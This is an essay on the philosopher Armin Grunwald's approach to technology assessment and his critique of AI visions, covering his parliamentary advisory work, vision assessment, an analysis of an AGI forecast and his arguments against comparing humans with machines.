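# Armin Grunwald on artificial intelligence: technology assessment and the critique of AI visions

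## Who is Armin Grunwald, and whom does Grunwald advise on AI?

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who studies the consequences of technology and advises politicians on them. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology he runs ITAS, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis. He also heads the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament. He has held a chair in philosophy and ethics of technology in Karlsruhe since 2007. Much of his writing on AI deals with claims about its future. He took up the subject for general readers in *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The inferior human being"), which ITAS's *Publications* (2024) dates to 2018 and other references date to 2019.

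Grunwald came to technology assessment indirectly, as he recounts in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), a long written interview with Giovanni Frigo, a colleague at ITAS. He trained in theoretical solid-state physics and avoided anything practical. After his doctorate he needed money and went into the software industry, where the work included luggage-handling software for a new airport. He calls the change a shock. He began to study philosophy as a counterweight, and Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a founding text of critical theory, became his new frame of reference.

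Then, in 1990, the local newspaper reported that the Bundestag had founded an office for technology assessment. Grunwald was 30 and had never heard the term. His first job in the field was at the German Aerospace Center, and he later became deputy to the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann at an academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler. He took over ITAS in October 1999 and TAB in 2002, and he plans to retire in 2027. He says he kept from physics the demand that every step of an argument be open to checking. His years in software, when he read critical theory in the evenings, convinced him that technology is ambivalent.

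### What technology assessment does

Technology assessment is research on the possible consequences of a technology, done for people who have to make decisions about it. It began in the US Congress as a service to legislators, and it is mainly concerned with unintended consequences. Grunwald follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in holding that the gravest of these come from technology that works. Combustion engines work as intended, and they warm the climate. Social media spread messages quickly and anonymously, as designed, and that includes hate speech. People notice a breakdown and repair it, but the harm from a smoothly running technology may take decades to appear. Grunwald applies this point to AI, where developers may build a system for a good purpose and still cause consequences, once many people use it, that nobody would defend.

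Grunwald divides technology assessment into three settings. In policy advice, researchers work for a parliament or ministry on matters such as safety standards, public funding and the labour market. In public dialogue, they bring citizens and interest groups into the discussion. In engineering, they work with developers while the product can still be changed. Grunwald supports the engineering work but does not expect it to be enough, because people use things in ways their designers never thought of, and good values at the design stage cannot determine that use in advance.

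In all three settings, the researchers are supposed to think in alternatives. Grunwald likes to compare them to a mapmaker who draws the roads and marks what taking each would involve, but leaves the choice of destination to the traveller. He also uses the political scientist Roger Pielke's term "honest broker" for an adviser who widens the range of options. Politicians and companies often say that there is no alternative to what they want, and an adviser who presents three workable alternatives weakens their case.

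The results take the form of if/then chains. A hypothetical assessment of software that ranks welfare applications might conclude that if caseworkers have a few minutes per file and must justify in writing every departure from the ranking, then most will follow it. The researchers vouch for the link between the conditions and the result. They have no mandate to bring the conditions about, which is a matter for elected politicians. The "if" part can contain values as well as facts, and Grunwald wants all of them stated openly because ideology gets in through hidden premises.

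Someone who asks what AI will do to office jobs gets a set of conditionals, and may reasonably feel that this is not an answer. The analysts also choose which conditions to examine and how to word them. In a 1999 article that Frigo quotes at length, Grunwald conceded that although TAB's statutes forbid it to make prescriptive recommendations, description and prescription cannot be cleanly separated, because the choice of terms already carries evaluations. He has since moved further from neutrality, and now defends a technology assessment based on democracy, human rights and sustainable development. In his view, a dictator who commissioned a careful study of the side effects of surveillance technology would not be doing technology assessment, because the people under surveillance would have no part in it.

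Frigo also asks whether an AI system could do the job. Grunwald says that it could only simulate it. AI extends patterns in old data and can't think against the data as people can. It judges relevance by frequency, whereas researchers scanning the horizon look for weak signals. It also consults no citizens or stakeholders, and nobody can trace how it reached its result. The first two reasons are weak because they describe a simple statistical program better than the models of 2026, which a user can tell to look for rare signals. The reason about participation does not depend on what AI can do. If the people affected must take part for the result to count, a machine that predicts their views correctly still leaves them out. Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool for analysing data and simulating possible futures.

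### TAB and its consensus rule

The Bundestag voted to set up its own technology assessment office (TAB) on 16 November 1989. One aim, according to TAB (2016), was to reduce the federal government's advantage in information over parliament. ITAS has run the office since 1990. The Bundestag committee responsible for research and technology assessment decides the office's work programme, and other committees can propose topics. A standing group of rapporteurs, made up of one from each parliamentary group and the committee's chair, is responsible for technology assessment. By its 25th anniversary, TAB had delivered nearly 200 studies, and its topics at the time ranged from digital media in schools to how summer time had worked out.

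The parliamentary groups on the committee have to agree on TAB's agenda, on the commissioning of each study, and on the approval of its results. Grunwald thinks this protects independence. Since conservatives and socialists must both agree, neither can order a report to suit themselves. The researchers carry out each study with scientific autonomy, which the contract between the Bundestag and the institution operating TAB guarantees.

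This is a good argument that the reports won't be partisan, because a slanted report would fail at the approval stage and its writers know that. But the rule also lets any one group keep a question off the agenda, and it doesn't protect against a belief that all the groups share. It is also awkward that the clients guarantee the researchers' autonomy and then approve the results.

Grunwald himself sees the danger of shared beliefs. He tells Frigo that technology assessment must be part of "the system" to have any effect, by which he means parliamentary democracy, the market economy and national policy. Being part of the system makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to criticise its basic convictions. He gives the example of researchers who question unlimited economic growth. They might meet resistance instead of starting a debate, and in the worst case lose their funding or their institute. Fear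 of this could lead to "self-censorship" and a bias towards the status quo. He is speaking of the whole field and does not say that TAB has censored itself. He adds that the problems are serious but "not lethal", since the field has learned to live with them.

The fear has some basis. The US Congress closed its assessment office in 1995, and Grunwald was shaken enough to leave the field for a few months. Germany's leading institution at the time, the academy in Baden-Württemberg, closed in 2002. ITAS came under gentler pressure when German politics turned towards competitiveness and Grunwald's superior in Karlsruhe suggested renaming it "something with innovation". ITAS kept its name, but TAB added innovation studies to its programme. Grunwald considers this a successful adjustment, though a critic could call it a mild case of what he warns about.

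ITAS has more freedom than TAB because it receives basic funding from the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, and its staff agree not to become dependent on companies. After several conflicts with institute directors and members of the Bundestag, Grunwald advises settling the right to publish before a project starts and turning down doubtful projects early. Under a consensus rule, the belief about AI least likely to be examined is probably that Germany must adopt the technology quickly or fall behind. The committee would more readily approve a study of how to adopt AI well than a study of whether to adopt it in some field at all.

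### Advice on AI

TAB was working on AI before the current wave. The Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda had suggested a project on the dissolving boundary between humans and machines, covering robotics and neurotechnology (devices coupled to the brain or nerves). In the project's first report, no. 167, TAB compared the leading visions of the future with the state of research and found many of the expectations largely speculative. It did not expect the foreseeable future to bring either a socially significant technical optimisation of human nature or an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines build ever more intelligent machines.

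Like the others, that judgement was conditional. TAB tied it to the state of technology at the time, which has since changed with the arrival of large language models. TAB's other finding has held up better. The researchers saw that technology was already unsettling, in less obvious ways, the ideas of responsibility, self-determination and identity on which law and morality rest. They then examined nursing care as a test case, and Grunwald recalls that a study of care robots for the Bundestag led to the question of what society means by good care.

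These findings are TAB's, and Grunwald is responsible for them as its head. His own contribution to the anniversary event on 2 December 2015 was a lecture on images of the future in which technology moves under the human skin, first to repair and then to add new functions. He said the underlying question was whether technology can and should be used to develop the human species further. In April 2023 TAB published a background paper on ChatGPT and similar language models, covering how they work, their possible uses and their likely effects.

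Grunwald has also sat on bodies that do make recommendations. One was the federal ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which issued its final report in June 2017. Its members put human life above property and animals, and ruled out programming vehicles to choose between people by age or sex in an unavoidable accident.

The other is the German Ethics Council, which advises the federal government and parliament. Its members serve unpaid four-year terms, renewable once. The president of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble, appointed Grunwald on the federal government's proposal, effective 14 February 2021 (German Ethics Council 2021). Grunwald took the seat of Gethmann, his former director. His single term ended on 13 February 2025, and the moral theologian Jochen Sautermeister succeeded him on 1 March.

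The Council published its opinion on AI, "Mensch und Maschine" (Humans and Machines), on 20 March 2023. Schäuble had asked for it in October 2020, before Grunwald joined. The philosopher Judith Simon chaired the working group that drafted it, with Julian Nida-Rümelin as vice-chair. Grunwald belonged to the group and contributed expertise on technological change and technology assessment. Because the opinion is a collective text, not every sentence may reflect his own view.

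The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) bases its argument, in summary, on a strict concept of action, in which to act is to do something on purpose and under control. On this view, machines do not act, whatever changes they cause, because they have no intentions of their own. Responsibility therefore lies with the people behind them. The Council calls the human capacity to originate events "authorship" and treats it as the basis of autonomy. Its main test for any use of AI is therefore whether the system expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action.

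The Council partly assumes that machines lack intentions, which is disputed. One can still apply the test without knowing anything about a machine's inner life, because the test concerns what happens to people when they hand over a task.

The Council organises its analysis around the terms expansion, diminishment and replacement. People replace human work with machines deliberately, but diminishment can develop gradually without anyone wanting it. The clearest mechanism the Council describes for this is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computed result more readily than a human one. For example, an office might introduce a program that only advises. The staff find it easier to follow the advice than to dispute it, and eventually the program is in effect making the decisions, although the rules still say that a human does.

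The Council applied the test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and its conclusions are less hostile to AI than its vocabulary suggests. It holds that all suitable patients must have access to an AI application where careful studies show that it beats conventional treatment, and that doctors should train against the loss of their own skills. In administration, the German Ethics Council (2023) wants people to have a guaranteed examination of their individual case and a right to object. The medical example also shows a gap in the test. The same program may expand what patients can do and diminish what doctors can do, and the test gives no rule for weighing the two. Simon answered that one must pinpoint who gains and who loses, which is necessary but leaves the weighing to somebody else, much as an if/then chain does.

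Grunwald commented in a press release that his university issued four days after the opinion, reproduced in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "We insist that humans continue to have the last word," he said, speaking for the Council. He singled out automation bias as a possible cause of a "creeping loss" of autonomy and freedom. In his view, even delegating a decision completely can serve human autonomy, provided that nobody suffers discrimination, each case is considered individually, and experts keep control where a person's fate is at stake. He wanted each application judged in its circumstances and rejected blanket praise or condemnation of AI.

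Grunwald goes further than his Council co-signatories in criticizing the belief that technology dictates its own course. The Council describes technology and society as shaping each other, and grants that economic pressures and technical dynamics push people to adapt. In the interview with Frigo, Grunwald calls the belief in a self-directed technology an "ideology of the powerful" because it hides the role of the companies that steer AI.

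## How can one assess an AI future that nobody can predict?

If technology does not determine its own course, the future of AI depends partly on decisions that people have not made yet, which nobody can measure. "We don't have any data from the future," Grunwald says in the interview with Frigo. Assessors usually deal with this by using a model from economics or engineering to project present knowledge forward. That works tolerably well for a new motorway, because planners have data from existing ones.

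In the early 2000s, members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted to know what nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, would bring. The usual assessment methods did not work because there were almost no products to examine. Environmental impact assessment has to stand up in court, so it needs sound data, and there were none. Classical risk analysis could not start either. The assessors still had to answer, so they studied the many claims people were making about nanotechnology's future. Twenty years later the products exist, and the usual methods work on them.

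David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what it will lead to. Once they can see the consequences, they have invested so much money and effort that they can hardly change it. The field calls this the Collingridge dilemma. Taken strictly, it makes technology assessment impossible, since the advice always comes too early or too late.

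Grunwald replies that the strict division between early and late exists only in theory, and that assessment always works somewhere in between. Early thinking about human enhancement (the use of technology to raise abilities beyond the healthy norm) helps clarify terms and identify what is new and what is at stake. Once fields of application come into view, assessors can build scenarios. When the question is concrete, such as whether manufacturers should use nanoparticles to keep food fresh, they can offer specific options for labelling and consumer protection. Late in development, they can work with engineers on the design itself.

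This removes the strict choice between knowledge and influence, but the trade-off remains. Someone who assesses a technology midway through its development has some of each, and may not have enough of either. The reply also assumes that this middle period lasts long enough to be useful. Grunwald acknowledges the difficulty, telling Frigo that careful analysis takes time and that assessment will always come too late if innovation speeds up enough. AI is the obvious candidate, since developers release new models every few months.

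### Images of the future as facts about the present

Grunwald's method for the early stage starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between *present futures*, the images of the future that people hold now, and *future presents*, the states of affairs that will actually exist when the time comes. Researchers can examine only present futures. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald traces this idea back to Augustine, who held that past, present and future are really a present of things past, a present of things present and a present of things future. People can act only now, even when they act with some picture of 2040 in mind.

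In his German essay *Technikzukünfte als Forschungsgegenstand der Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften*, Grunwald stresses that people produce pictures of the future rather than discover them. An analyst can therefore take such a picture apart and sort its ingredients: established knowledge, estimates that present knowledge supports (such as population trends), assumptions that everything else will stay the same, suppositions made for convenience, value judgements about what a good society looks like, and sometimes plain utopia. A confident sentence about the future may contain all of these with nothing to distinguish them.

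The distinction also changes what counts as success. Grunwald's example is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which extrapolated from the effects of the pesticide DDT to a world without birds. That world did not come about, in large part because the book alarmed people and governments banned the pesticide. The book was therefore a very successful warning, even though it failed as a prediction.

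How far such images can guide a decision depends on how far they agree with one another. Grunwald (2013), in *Modes of orientation provided by futures studies*, distinguishes three cases:

| State of the available futures | What an adviser can offer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They largely converge | A prediction, around which people can optimise | Pupil numbers, for planning schools |
| They differ moderately | Scenarios, and measures that hold up in several of them | Energy supply |
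| They diverge too far | Interpretation of the futures themselves | Early nanotechnology |

Different questions about AI belong in different rows. Next year's electricity demand from data centres is close to the first row, and the effect of AI on office work over ten years probably belongs in the second. Someone also has to judge when futures "diverge too far". If nine specialists roughly agree and a tenth expects the end of the world, an adviser who sees divergence has given the tenth opinion some weight, and so has already judged how plausible it is. But interpretation, as Grunwald conceives it, is supposed to work without such a judgement.

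### From a story to a research budget

Grunwald argues that far-fetched images of the future are worth studying because they have effects whether or not they come true. *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (Grunwald 2017), which deals with new and emerging science and technology (NEST), explains how. A laboratory result starts a public debate only when somebody connects it with a story about society. For example, one person may present enhancement technology as a way to even out unfair differences between people, and another as a way to win the competition for top positions. Listeners will see different opportunities and risks in the same technology depending on which story they hear.

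The first story has an advantage because others reply in its terms. Critics contest it, supporters embellish it, and politicians and funding bodies respond to the version then in circulation. The funding changes what researchers do, and their results give people material for new stories. Grunwald calls this a hermeneutic circle. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer used the circle to describe how each round of reading or conversation changes the understanding people bring to the next.

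Nanotechnology is Grunwald's main case. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the field an early stimulus in a 1959 lecture, and the engineer Eric Drexler gave it a stronger one in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine that could build any object atom by atom. Grunwald considers the idea scientifically refuted and says that nobody made any progress towards building one. Yet the US government promoted its National Nanotechnology Initiative with the phrase "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy turned the same ideas into a warning about losing control of technology. Enthusiasm gave way to fear, and after some years the debate turned to routine questions about everyday products.

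Germany's fast breeder reactor shows how much money a failed vision can cost. Engineers and politicians hoped that this type of reactor, which produces new nuclear fuel as it runs, would supply almost unlimited energy. They built one at Kalkar for about seven billion marks. Public support for nuclear power collapsed during construction, and the finished plant never produced electricity.

These cases show that a vision can accompany large real effects without coming true, but they are weaker evidence that the vision caused those effects. Officials sold the nanotechnology programme with a slogan borrowed from Drexler, though they might have found the money anyway, since chemists and chip makers had their own reasons for wanting it. Grunwald himself writes that what decides whether such futures spread and take effect is "empirically completely unexplored". That is a large gap in a theory about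 their effects, and only detailed historical work on particular funding decisions could fill it.

The method developed in two steps. Grunwald and the political scientist John Grin edited the volume *Vision Assessment* in 2000, and by about 2005 the nanotechnology debate had given vision assessment plenty of material. In this analytic approach, the researcher separates the factual parts of a vision from the normative ones and looks for hidden premises. Grunwald added a hermeneutic approach in a 2014 article and a 2016 book. The researcher now also asks why people discuss a technology in these terms rather than others, and what this reveals about their hopes and fears.

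Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019), a group of 23 researchers that included Grunwald, give a political reason for the work in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*. They argue that every imagined future favours some options over others and may make them look inevitable. By showing how those options were selected, assessors can bring back the ones that were left out, including solutions with little or no technology. Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand (2023), in *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology*, present the approach as a way of understanding ourselves through the futures we imagine. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, from the field's current handbook, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) call it a "correction and extension" of the older assessment of consequences, which continues alongside it.

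### An illustration: Shane Legg's 65%

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks one expects of an ordinary person. Grunwald's questions apply quite well to this estimate. The answers below are illustrative and are not his own.

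The first step is to identify what the estimate takes for granted. Part of it rests on knowledge, since anyone can test what current models do. Part rests on the expectation that progress will continue at roughly its recent pace. That expectation assumes that other things stay equal, for example that no war cuts off the supply of chips, investors keep paying, and no government orders a halt. The definition also involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which tasks count as the ordinary range of human thinking, and whether comforting a friend or noticing that a child is unwell belongs on the list. A stricter list would lower the percentage even if the machines stayed the same.

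The analysis also covers the author's hopes and interests. Legg co-founded a company whose stated aim is to build AGI. Predicting an early date can help such a company attract money and staff, but it can also draw the attention of regulators, and someone worried about AGI has good reason to publish an early date too. Legg also sees unreleased work that outsiders don't. His position therefore gives him both better evidence and a motive to exaggerate, and the analysis can't show which matters more.

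The estimate might lead a minister to bring forward a law, a student to switch from translation to nursing, or rival companies to speed up. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, describes a similar mechanism behind Moore's law, the expectation that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers treated this expectation as if it were a law of nature because each suspected that the others would keep pace, and by acting on it they made it come true. AGI estimates could work in the same way if every laboratory plans for the date when it expects the others to achieve AGI. A percentage attached to a year also directs attention to when AGI will come and away from whether anyone should build it.

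None of this helps determine whether 65% is correct. The outcome alone will not settle it either, because an event with a probability of 65% fails to happen about one time in three. To judge Legg as a forecaster, one would need many of his estimates and a count of how often he was right at each level of confidence. That takes statistics and a clear definition of the event, and interpretation can help only somewhat with the definition and not with the statistics.

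### Objections to the method

Two analysts could read Legg's estimate differently, and it is not obvious how to decide between their readings. Wenzel Mehnert, who works within the approach, complains that Grunwald "remains broad" about procedure and that his lists of questions are together overwhelming. Mehnert proposes sorting the questions with a scheme from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. *Prefiguration* covers the culture a vision comes from, which for AGI includes decades of films and promises. In 1961, for example, IBM announced that it would give top priority to artificial consciousness, while its machines continued to serve mainly as weapons systems. *Configuration* covers the vision's form and medium, and *refiguration* covers what people do with the vision afterwards. Their actions become part of the culture behind the next vision, which is why the scheme is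 called the Futures Circle.

The scheme helps an analyst avoid omissions, but it contains no rule for choosing between two readings. Mehnert does not want one and argues that a single strict method would oversimplify the subject. *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA*, by the philosopher Martin Sand (2023), aims only "towards a toolbox". The most checkable proposal comes from linguistics, in Janich's *Hermeneutical understanding* (2024), which offers categories for how speakers in technology debates attribute knowledge and ignorance to each other and refer to past, present and future. Two researchers can apply these categories to the same speech and compare their results. That would make the description of a debate more reliable, though not necessarily the conclusions drawn from it.

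Sand also worries about whose futures receive attention. In *On "not having a future"*, Sand (2019) describes a meeting in Los Angeles in August 1977, where about a thousand enthusiasts heard the physicist Gerard O'Neill present his plans for space colonies. A few laid-off workers stood outside with signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". Assessors have written at length about visions like O'Neill's and Drexler's but little about what the people outside wanted, and so have helped make the visions of a small, well-educated and mostly male group look like *the* future. An analyst who picks a DeepMind founder's estimate to work on does the same. Analysts can use the same method to interview care workers or call-centre staff about the future, but this takes deliberate effort.

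Politicians may object that this kind of assessment gives them little help. Suppose a committee has to decide in early 2027 whether to pay for the retraining of office workers. It learns that Legg's estimate rests on certain assumptions and serves certain interests, but it still has to vote. Grunwald largely concedes the point. He tells Frigo that the more speculative the consequences are, the less they can guide concrete political decisions. At that stage, the work prepares for later assessments. This limit is uncomfortable if Legg is right, because his date leaves the committee less than a year. The committee would do better to consider one scenario in which capable systems arrive by 2028 and another in which they take ten more years, and to look for measures that are worth their cost in both. Grunwald's scheme allows for this, provided that nobody treats AGI as pure speculation from the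 start.

That proviso leads to the most serious difficulty, which is that an analyst trained to read futures as expressions of the present may treat a testable forecast as only a symptom of the present. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Legg's interests are a reason to check the estimate, but they don't make it false. In the article on assigning meaning, Grunwald says that the hermeneutic turn frees the analyst from assumptions about how probable or plausible a future is. A few paragraphs later he asks whether it makes sense to discuss these futures without such assumptions, and leaves the question to further research.

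Grunwald probably can't set plausibility aside, because he wants to hold people responsible for the effects of spreading their visions. Someone who empties a theatre by shouting "fire" has acted well only if there was smoke, even though the crowd runs either way. Likewise, one can't say whether Legg was right to publish a figure of 65% without asking how good his grounds were.

In the German essay, Grunwald says that when people produce futures by scientific means, one may and must demand a transparent and scientifically tenable chain of reasons. For AGI, this means asking which abilities count, who measured them, how fast they have improved, and how earlier forecasts turned out. Assessors of nanotechnology in 2000 could do little of this for the assembler, because there was no early version to test. Working AI systems already exist, so anyone who wants to know whether Legg is right can start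 by examining them.

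## Does AI make human beings inferior?

Most tests of AI measure how well a machine does something that people do, so anyone who examines working AI systems will soon compare them with people. In *Der unterlegene Mensch* (2019), Grunwald asks what follows for people when the machine performs better. The book came out in November 2018 but has 2019 printed in it, so both dates are cited.

In the preface, Grunwald describes himself as an optimist, or at least a calm person, who enjoys films about the end of humanity. He still worries that impact assessment, ethics and clever regulation may not be enough to keep technology on a humane path. He distinguishes worry, which shakes people out of their routine and gets them to act, from fear, which paralyses them like a rabbit that stares at a snake until it is eaten. Because he tells the two apart by their effects, a writer can't know beforehand which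 one a warning will cause.

The book aims to take the public's worries about digital technology seriously and test how well founded each one is. *The inferior human being* (2018), ITAS's announcement of the book, lists dependence, total surveillance, mass job losses, manipulated opinion and loss of control. Grunwald dismisses some worries and confirms others. He was surprised how often the worries that filled the media turned out not to be the real ones and had deeper problems behind them. The gloomy title is partly a provocation, since he called the last chapter "Der überlegene Mensch" (The superior human being).

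TATuP, a German journal of technology assessment, published a two-page review of Grunwald's *Der unterlegene Mensch* (2019) the year the book came out. The reviewer kept the book's title and added a subtitle that places digitalisation between hope and dread. This suits the book, whose first chapter sets stories of paradise beside stories of doom. In *Kartierung der Problemfelder und ethischer Kompass*, the philosopher Christoph Hubig replied to an article by Grunwald on the ethics of digitalisation. He approved of Grunwald's refusal to give simple answers like those in the many manifestos and guidelines, and compared the article to a map of unfamiliar ground. A reader looking for guidance on what to do could make the same comparison as a criticism.

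### The comparison argument

Grunwald summarised his main argument in a lecture at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria in July 2019. *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* (Grunwald 2020), the printed text of the lecture, retells three stories that were circulating in the media. In the first, a digital teacher talks with thirty pupils at once, tells each of them something different, never loses patience and marks without favouritism. In the second, a digital judge goes through all the files of legal history in a fraction of a second and takes neither side. In the third, a policy machine authorised by the Bundestag has access to all of society's data, works out the best solution to a problem under ethical guidelines set by the Bundestag, and turns it into law.

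In such stories, human teachers, judges and politicians are selfish, moody, easily tired and sometimes corrupt, and the politicians care more about power than about the issues they are supposed to address. The machines have every quality one would want in a good teacher or judge, and programmers will remove any remaining faults. Grunwald grants that the complaints are partly true. Teachers, judges and politicians do fail, some abuse their power, and much of what people organise goes badly.

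Grunwald finds the mistake in the comparison itself. The storytellers compare person and machine on a finite list of specifications, as children compare cars in the card game where the higher top speed wins the trick. This works, he argues, only if one regards the person as a digital machine too, a sort of "computer on two legs". By that measure, human beings are already inferior to a pocket calculator. This inferiority results from the scale the storytellers chose, not from any study of people.

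Grunwald's argument holds even if algorithms and robots one day do better than people at everything that can be compared in this technical way, which he thinks quite possible. He calls it trivial that a machine does its own task better than people, since otherwise nobody would need it. Cranes lift more than people can, and railways carry more. He compares saying that the future belongs to digital technology because it is better to saying that the future belongs to the spade because it digs better holes than the hand.

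Grunwald moves too quickly, though, from comparing humans with machines to picturing humans as machines. A farmer who compares how much a horse and a tractor can plough in a day need not believe that the horse is an engine, only that both can pull a plough. A patient can likewise ask whether a program or a radiologist misses fewer tumours. The German Ethics Council, with Grunwald in the working group, relied on such comparisons when it said that patients must have access to AI that outperforms conventional treatment. The machine picture comes in later, when someone concludes that people who are worse at these tasks are worse overall, and then demands that they step aside. Grunwald partly allows for this, because he also asks how complete the comparison is and how far its conclusions reach. His argument is strong against the demand that people step aside, but it gives little reason to reject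 the comparison itself.

The spade example is also a poor guide to what happens when machines improve at many things at once. A labourer who loses work to an excavator can look for a job that machines do badly. If machines did nearly every paid task better and more cheaply, few such jobs would remain, even if each single improvement were as trivial as the spade. Grunwald defends the labourer's worth as a person, but that does not replace the lost income.

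### Law, ethics and friendship

Grunwald thinks that some human activities fall outside the comparison. An ethics algorithm would miss the point of ethics, he says, because it doesn't reflect on the difference between what is and what ought to be. An automatic judge would miss the point of law, because judges have to do more than carry out rules. They must weigh matters carefully to do justice to an individual case. His other examples are debates about the meaning of justice or sustainability, the invention of utopias, love, trust, solidarity and poetry.

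He could mean two different things by these examples, and he doesn't separate them. He may mean that machines cannot weigh a case. His main argument did not need this kind of claim about performance, and the claim now looks weak. The judge he imagines applies fixed rules, but a language model of 2026 can write several pages on why a rule fits one tenant's case and not another's, and can explain the gap between is and ought. Whether it "reflects" on that gap depends on what one thinks reflection requires beyond a good explanation.

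Or he may mean that handing these things to a machine would be a mistake however well it performed. Progress in AI wouldn't refute that claim, but each item on the list needs its own reason. The reason is easy to find for friendship, since somebody who exchanged a friend for a better listener would have misunderstood what a friend is. In law, the losing party is owed a judgment from somebody who can answer for it, and the Ethics Council held that only people can bear responsibility. It is much harder to say why a good contribution to a debate about sustainability should count for less because a machine wrote it.

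### "AI decides", "AI learns"

Grunwald thinks some of the fascination with AI and unease about it comes from the words people use. Journalists write that robots think and plan and that algorithms learn, and they ask whether the computer in a self-driving car may make life-and-death decisions. Grunwald replies that these machines calculate and evaluate data, and that describing them with verbs for human activities gives them a dignity they don't have.

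In the interview with Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald describes two ways of looking at a robot. People can see it as an artefact made for a purpose, like a wheelchair or a washing machine, or as a new neighbour on the planet, almost human but free of human weaknesses. He thinks decades of science fiction have made the neighbour the more familiar image. Factory planners, for example, expect people and robots to cooperate "on equal footing", and he asks whether this means the robot will have equal rights or a say in decisions. He also asks what an AI equivalent of shame, guilt or consolation would look like, and whether showing an emotion is the same as having one.

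Hardly anyone, including Grunwald, can keep to the stricter vocabulary. Earlier in the same lecture he says that digital technology has become able to learn, and that this ability may gradually pass from people to machines. Engineers say a program learns when its results improve with data, and a substitute as short is hard to find.

His statement to Frigo that AI "just calculates" also proves less than he wants. It correctly describes what happens in the chip. In a brain, cells pass electrical and chemical signals to each other, and Grunwald would rightly object if somebody concluded from this that people never decide anything. He may be right that AI has neither a will nor intentions, but the fact that it calculates doesn't establish this.

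He has a better argument about responsibility, which holds whatever machines are like inside. When Frigo asks about a world "dominated by AI", Grunwald answers that AI cannot dominate anything by itself. People transfer their own decisions to it, trust the results, and then call the outcome dominance. Suppose a housing office installs a program that rejects a woman's application. Saying "the program rejected her" is convenient, but it leaves out the manager who bought the program and the councillors who cut the staff. Grunwald's stricter way of speaking would include them. He is less convincing when he says that "we humans" are guilty of giving up control, because the applicant gave up nothing. He adds that companies stand behind the systems and profit from them, and they bear more responsibility than she does.

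### Dependence

In the first chapter of the book, Grunwald retells a story from the philosopher Hegel. A master has a servant who does everything for him. The master forgets how to do what life requires, comes to depend on the servant, and has to make sure the servant is well. In the end the servant is the real master. Grunwald calls it fatal that the change happens unnoticed.

He applies the story to the internet. Nobody could switch it off without ruining the world economy, so people have to look after it for their own sake. He asks whether people are turning from the masters of technology into its servants, or already have. He says politicians and business leaders mostly treat the way into the digital future as a one-way street and argue only about who gets there first.

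Hegel's master loses a skill, as a doctor may by letting a program read every scan, whereas dependence on the internet is mostly a matter of organisation. Plenty of people still know how to keep accounts on paper, but no large bank could go back to paper next week. An office manager can counter the loss of skill with training. The reorganisation is harder to undo because suppliers, customers and competitors have all changed in the same way. The story also fits poorly with Grunwald's own advice about language, because it compares the internet, which on his account wants nothing, to a servant who wants something.

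Dependence alone is not much of an objection, either. City dwellers depend on their waterworks, and few feel subordinate to them. Grunwald's stronger objection is that dependence makes mistakes hard to correct. For a long time people developed technology by trial and error, hoping for the best and repairing what went wrong, which only works if they can turn back. Germany found it hard to give up nuclear energy and is finding it much harder to give up oil, coal and gas. Grunwald expects digital technology to create even stronger dependence and possibly a point of no return, so he calls it grossly negligent to rely on trial and error there. A hospital that uses AI could apply this by finding out how long it can run without the system, preferably through a test on an ordinary day.

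### People who describe themselves as machines

The other danger is the picture of human beings that the comparison implies. In *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie*, Grunwald (2026) calls it the digital image of the human being. In this picture, the brain is a computer that runs algorithms, memory is a data store, the sense organs are sensors and the nerves are data lines. He cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari for the view that people, like all other organisms, are algorithms. This description has no place for freedom and responsibility, which people have long regarded as essential to what they are.

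Comparisons of humans to machines are old. In 1748, when clockwork and Newton's mechanics fascinated educated Europeans, Julien Offray de La Mettrie described the human being as a mechanical machine. Grunwald concludes that people's images of themselves reflect the leading technology of their time. This is a reason to distrust the digital image of human beings, but it doesn't refute that image, because an idea can be inspired by current technology and still be correct. Some people also use the image without accepting all of it. A psychologist can learn something from modeling memory as storage without believing that remembering is only storage.

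Grunwald is more convincing on the consequences. He uses the term ableism, which usually refers to discrimination against disabled people, for the habit of reducing people to the sum of their abilities. He mentions it only briefly, but people with conditions such as dementia would suffer first. If a person's standing depends on their abilities, someone with dementia has less of it than a healthy neighbour, and both have less than a good program. He also sees people's roles changing as digital systems make decisions about them. A driver becomes a passenger in an autonomous car, and a worker becomes the "human factor" in a production plant.

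It is uncertain how many people really think of themselves this way. In his 2026 article, Grunwald writes that a negative self-image and a feeling of inferiority have spread, citing his own 2019 book. In the lecture he mentions a considerable response in the media and in surveys, but he gives no figures. He asks his own field to investigate. Technology assessors have treated people as decision-makers, experts, consumers or citizens and have taken the human being behind these roles for granted, which he calls a blind spot. He wants them to work with philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that asks what human beings are.

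### Can AI do technology assessment?

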